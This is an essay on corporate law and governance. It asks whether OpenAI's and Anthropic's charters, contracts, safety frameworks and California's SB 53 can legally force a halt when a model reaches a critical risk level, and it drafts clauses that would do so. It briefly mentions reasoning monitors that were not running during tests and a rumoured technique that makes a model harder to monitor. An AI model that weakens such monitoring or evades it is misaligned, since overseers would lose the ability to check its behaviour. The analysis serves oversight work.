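The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop and assist looks the most like a trigger for stopping. It begins with "if", names something to stop, and uses the words "triggering condition". A judge could hear evidence on whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Courts make comparable estimates when they calculate an injured worker's lost earnings. But the Charter offers those odds only as what a typical condition "might be" and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so someone at OpenAI would have to make a new decision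 before any duty arose.

It is also unclear who "we" refers to in the Charter, because OpenAI wrote it in 2018, when it had no PBC. A judge would have to decide whether "stop competing" meant withdrawing ChatGPT or only giving up work on more advanced models. Even if Not For Private Gain is right that the 2025 agreements oblige the PBC to adopt the Charter's principles, a judge would struggle to write an order enforcing the promise to stop competing.

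### A notice is not a halt

Every trigger that passes the test either gives somebody information or changes who sits on a board. A notice leads to a halt only if the recipient has the power to bring one about and uses it.

No clause in the table requires managers to tell the SSC or the Trust promptly when a model crosses a risk threshold. Such a clause would be easy to write because the company already records its test results. Complying would take very little effort, and the people with power over releases would no longer depend on managers choosing to tell them.

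### A model crosses the highest threshold and nobody acts

Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model has reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The SSC's members read the briefing and do nothing. The PBC then puts the model on sale with weak safeguards.

The members have not breached paragraph 11 of the memorandum by leaving their authority unused. A member who never opened the briefing might have breached their duty to the mission, but one who read it and made an honest mistake probably would not have. The mission-only clause applies to the PBC's directors, but a plaintiff would have to show that they considered something other than the mission.

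The Preparedness Framework comes closest to forbidding the release. As Not For Private Gain summarises it, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model once it rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, AI research, or biology and chemistry. This commitment has most of the features of a trigger, since the rating is recorded and the policy specifies that development stops. But the framework is a company policy, and the memorandum does not turn the framework's thresholds into limits.

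OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical in September 2026 did not by itself oblige anyone to do anything under the certificate or the memorandum.

A court would find even less to apply in Anthropic's texts. If the board released a model that had crossed the highest threshold in the company's safety policy, the directors would rely on section 365. The Trust's terms leave the trustees to judge when to step in.

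Trustees might find it hard to step in. According to Ortutay's account of the listing documents, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a director whose vote could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control that committee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor Ortutay interviewed, doubted that the trustees could always remove a majority of the board.

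### The committee orders a halt and management releases anyway

Suppose the SSC's members had voted to halt the same model. The chair sends the PBC's chief executive a signed order on Monday, and the PBC releases the model on Thursday.

The judge would need to know whether the committee gave the order, whether the company received it, and whether the model went on sale. A letter, an email log and the company's website would be enough to establish these facts, so no virologist would have to testify about how dangerous the model was.

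Paragraph 11 states no condition, but the members create one when they issue an order. A power to "require" safety measures means little unless the company must obey, so the order gives the PBC a duty to comply. The order also identifies the company and the required act, which is to keep this model off the market. The invented case therefore has all four parts of a trigger.

Courts often enforce one person's decision without reconsidering it. Under many building contracts, the owner must pay once the architect certifies that the work is complete. In a payment dispute, a judge normally checks whether the architect had the authority to sign the certificate and did so honestly, without reassessing the work.

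OpenAI's lawyers would probably focus on authority too. They might argue that the SSC's practice before October 2025 did not extend to such a model, or that a contract cannot override the PBC's board, although the certificate already limits what the board may consider on safety.

They might also claim that the committee had only made a request, which they could decline without disobeying an order. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described the two formal delays as requests. A committee that expects resistance should therefore hold a recorded vote, cite paragraph 11 and use the word "require".

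The nonprofit or an attorney general would still have to go to court, and quickly. A judge can order OpenAI to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if the company has published the model's weights, people will have copies that no court can recall.

An order also lasts only as long as the committee supports it. The nonprofit's board could presumably replace the members who voted for the halt with others who would lift it. OpenAI might not have to warn California, because a change of members is arguably not a change to the committee's authority.

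Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays partly answers this criticism, though a formal order would be stronger evidence.

### Could a court strike down a release decided for money?

The mission-only clause provides the best argument that OpenAI has already bound itself to stop in some cases. A Delaware company cannot validly act against its own certificate. If the directors approved a risky release to meet a revenue target, a judge could therefore declare the approval invalid and order the company to hold the model back.

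This is a serious argument, and Not For Private Gain calls the clause the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. Courts can also overturn decisions made for improper or invented reasons. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, seemed "contrived". The government could have tried again with a genuine reason, but it gave up because the forms had to be printed. Someone who successfully challenged an OpenAI release in court might similarly win only a delay, though a delay could be valuable.

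The plaintiff would first have to find a board decision. The clause binds directors, and managers may release many models without a board vote. The plaintiff would also have to show that the decision concerned a safety or security issue, a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined.

The hardest part would be proving what the directors considered. Strong evidence would be a slide on the revenue cost of delay in the papers for a meeting about safeguards, or a message in which a director worried about the share price. Directors with good lawyers will try to avoid creating such evidence, and their minutes will refer to the mission repeatedly. The clause doesn't expressly require proof that money changed the result, but a judge asked to withdraw a popular product would want to know whether the directors would have released it even if they hadn't considered money.

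The public evidence falls well short of proving that directors put stockholders first. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and noted that OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. That may have been careless, but it does not prove that the directors were favoring stockholders.

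The group also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. A board paper showing that the directors accepted this trade-off to improve profits would be close to ideal evidence.

Even with perfect evidence, the clause would not reliably stop the most dangerous releases, because directors could release a catastrophic model without breaching it if they honestly underestimated the danger. They could also breach it by considering a revenue forecast before releasing a harmless model.

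### Should the companies have used fixed triggers?

There is good reason to leave these decisions to boards and committees, because thresholds date quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 treated a model's power to persuade people as one of its main risk categories, and the version of April 2025 dropped that category. If OpenAI had copied the original list into its certificate, it would have had to obey a test that its safety staff no longer used. By September 2026 the newer version was also out of date. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it did not reflect the company's division into a nonprofit and a PBC.

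Judges also lack expertise in AI. The Court of Chancery's judges know mergers well, but they would need expert witnesses to tell them whether a test had measured a dangerous ability, and many of the best-informed witnesses would have worked for the companies. A badly designed trigger could make things worse, because a company that must stop after a high score has a reason to choose a test that its models will score low on, or to run no test.

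A careful drafter can reduce most of these problems. The clause can refer to thresholds that the company keeps up to date, require the SSC's consent before anyone loosens them, and oblige the company to run the tests. The clause can also make the stop temporary. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which gives traders time to think. The 7% figure is only an approximate marker of panic, and regulators have changed the thresholds since they introduced such halts after the 1987 crash. After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its most severe security alerts.

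Judges' lack of expertise is, if anything, a reason to prefer fixed triggers. A judge has to understand the model to decide whether its release was "responsible", but can decide whether OpenAI had recorded a Critical classification before the release just by reading a document. Judges can also learn technical subjects when they must, as Laster did with Akorn's laboratory data.

Boards will need discretion for most decisions about models, because most dangers are uncertain and most models have real benefits. Complete discretion is harder to justify when a model reaches the highest level on a company's own risk scale, because the company's staff have by then concluded that the model could do extreme harm, and a short compulsory stop would do little harm by comparison.

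### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds based on what their models can do, but these are in safety frameworks that the companies can revise. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives some of the promises in these frameworks legal force. It applies most strictly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce that risk.

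A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. So if the framework contained the sentence "we will not release a Critical model without an outside review", a court could apply it as a trigger.

However, SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise. It does not set the thresholds or require a developer to promise that it will ever stop. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty would also do little to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

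According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical level. The newer framework mostly covers models used outside the company, while the older one also covers internal use. The older one commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, but under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI's clearest promise to stop is therefore missing from the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, the law under which that promise could be enforced.

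California's attorney general could answer that the Preparedness Framework also counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that advertised a stricter policy than the one it followed would risk violating it. *Not For Private Gain* reports that some critics have claimed OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

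California's legislature had earlier passed a broader rule, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. "Unreasonable" is about as vague as "material", but the bill specified who had the duty and what they must not do. Judges could have worked out what "unreasonable" meant case by case, as they did with material adverse effects.

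### How to turn the committee's power into a duty

The nonprofit and the PBC could add one sentence to their contract and repeat it in the PBC's certificate:

*If OpenAI records that a model has reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the SSC shall order the PBC not to release it, and the PBC shall not release it, until the SSC certifies in writing that its safeguards meet a standard published before the model was tested.*

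The condition is a written record, and once it exists, the SSC and the PBC each have a duty to hold back the release. The SSC would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, but if it did nothing, the model would stay off the market. Under paragraph 11, the committee's inaction lets the release go ahead. OpenAI would also need a rule requiring it to test every major model, and the SSC would need a veto over changes to the definition of "Critical".

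Anthropic would need different wording, because the Trust cannot give orders about models. Anthropic's certificate could forbid the company to release a model above the highest threshold in its safety policy until a majority of the directors elected by the Trust approved the release.
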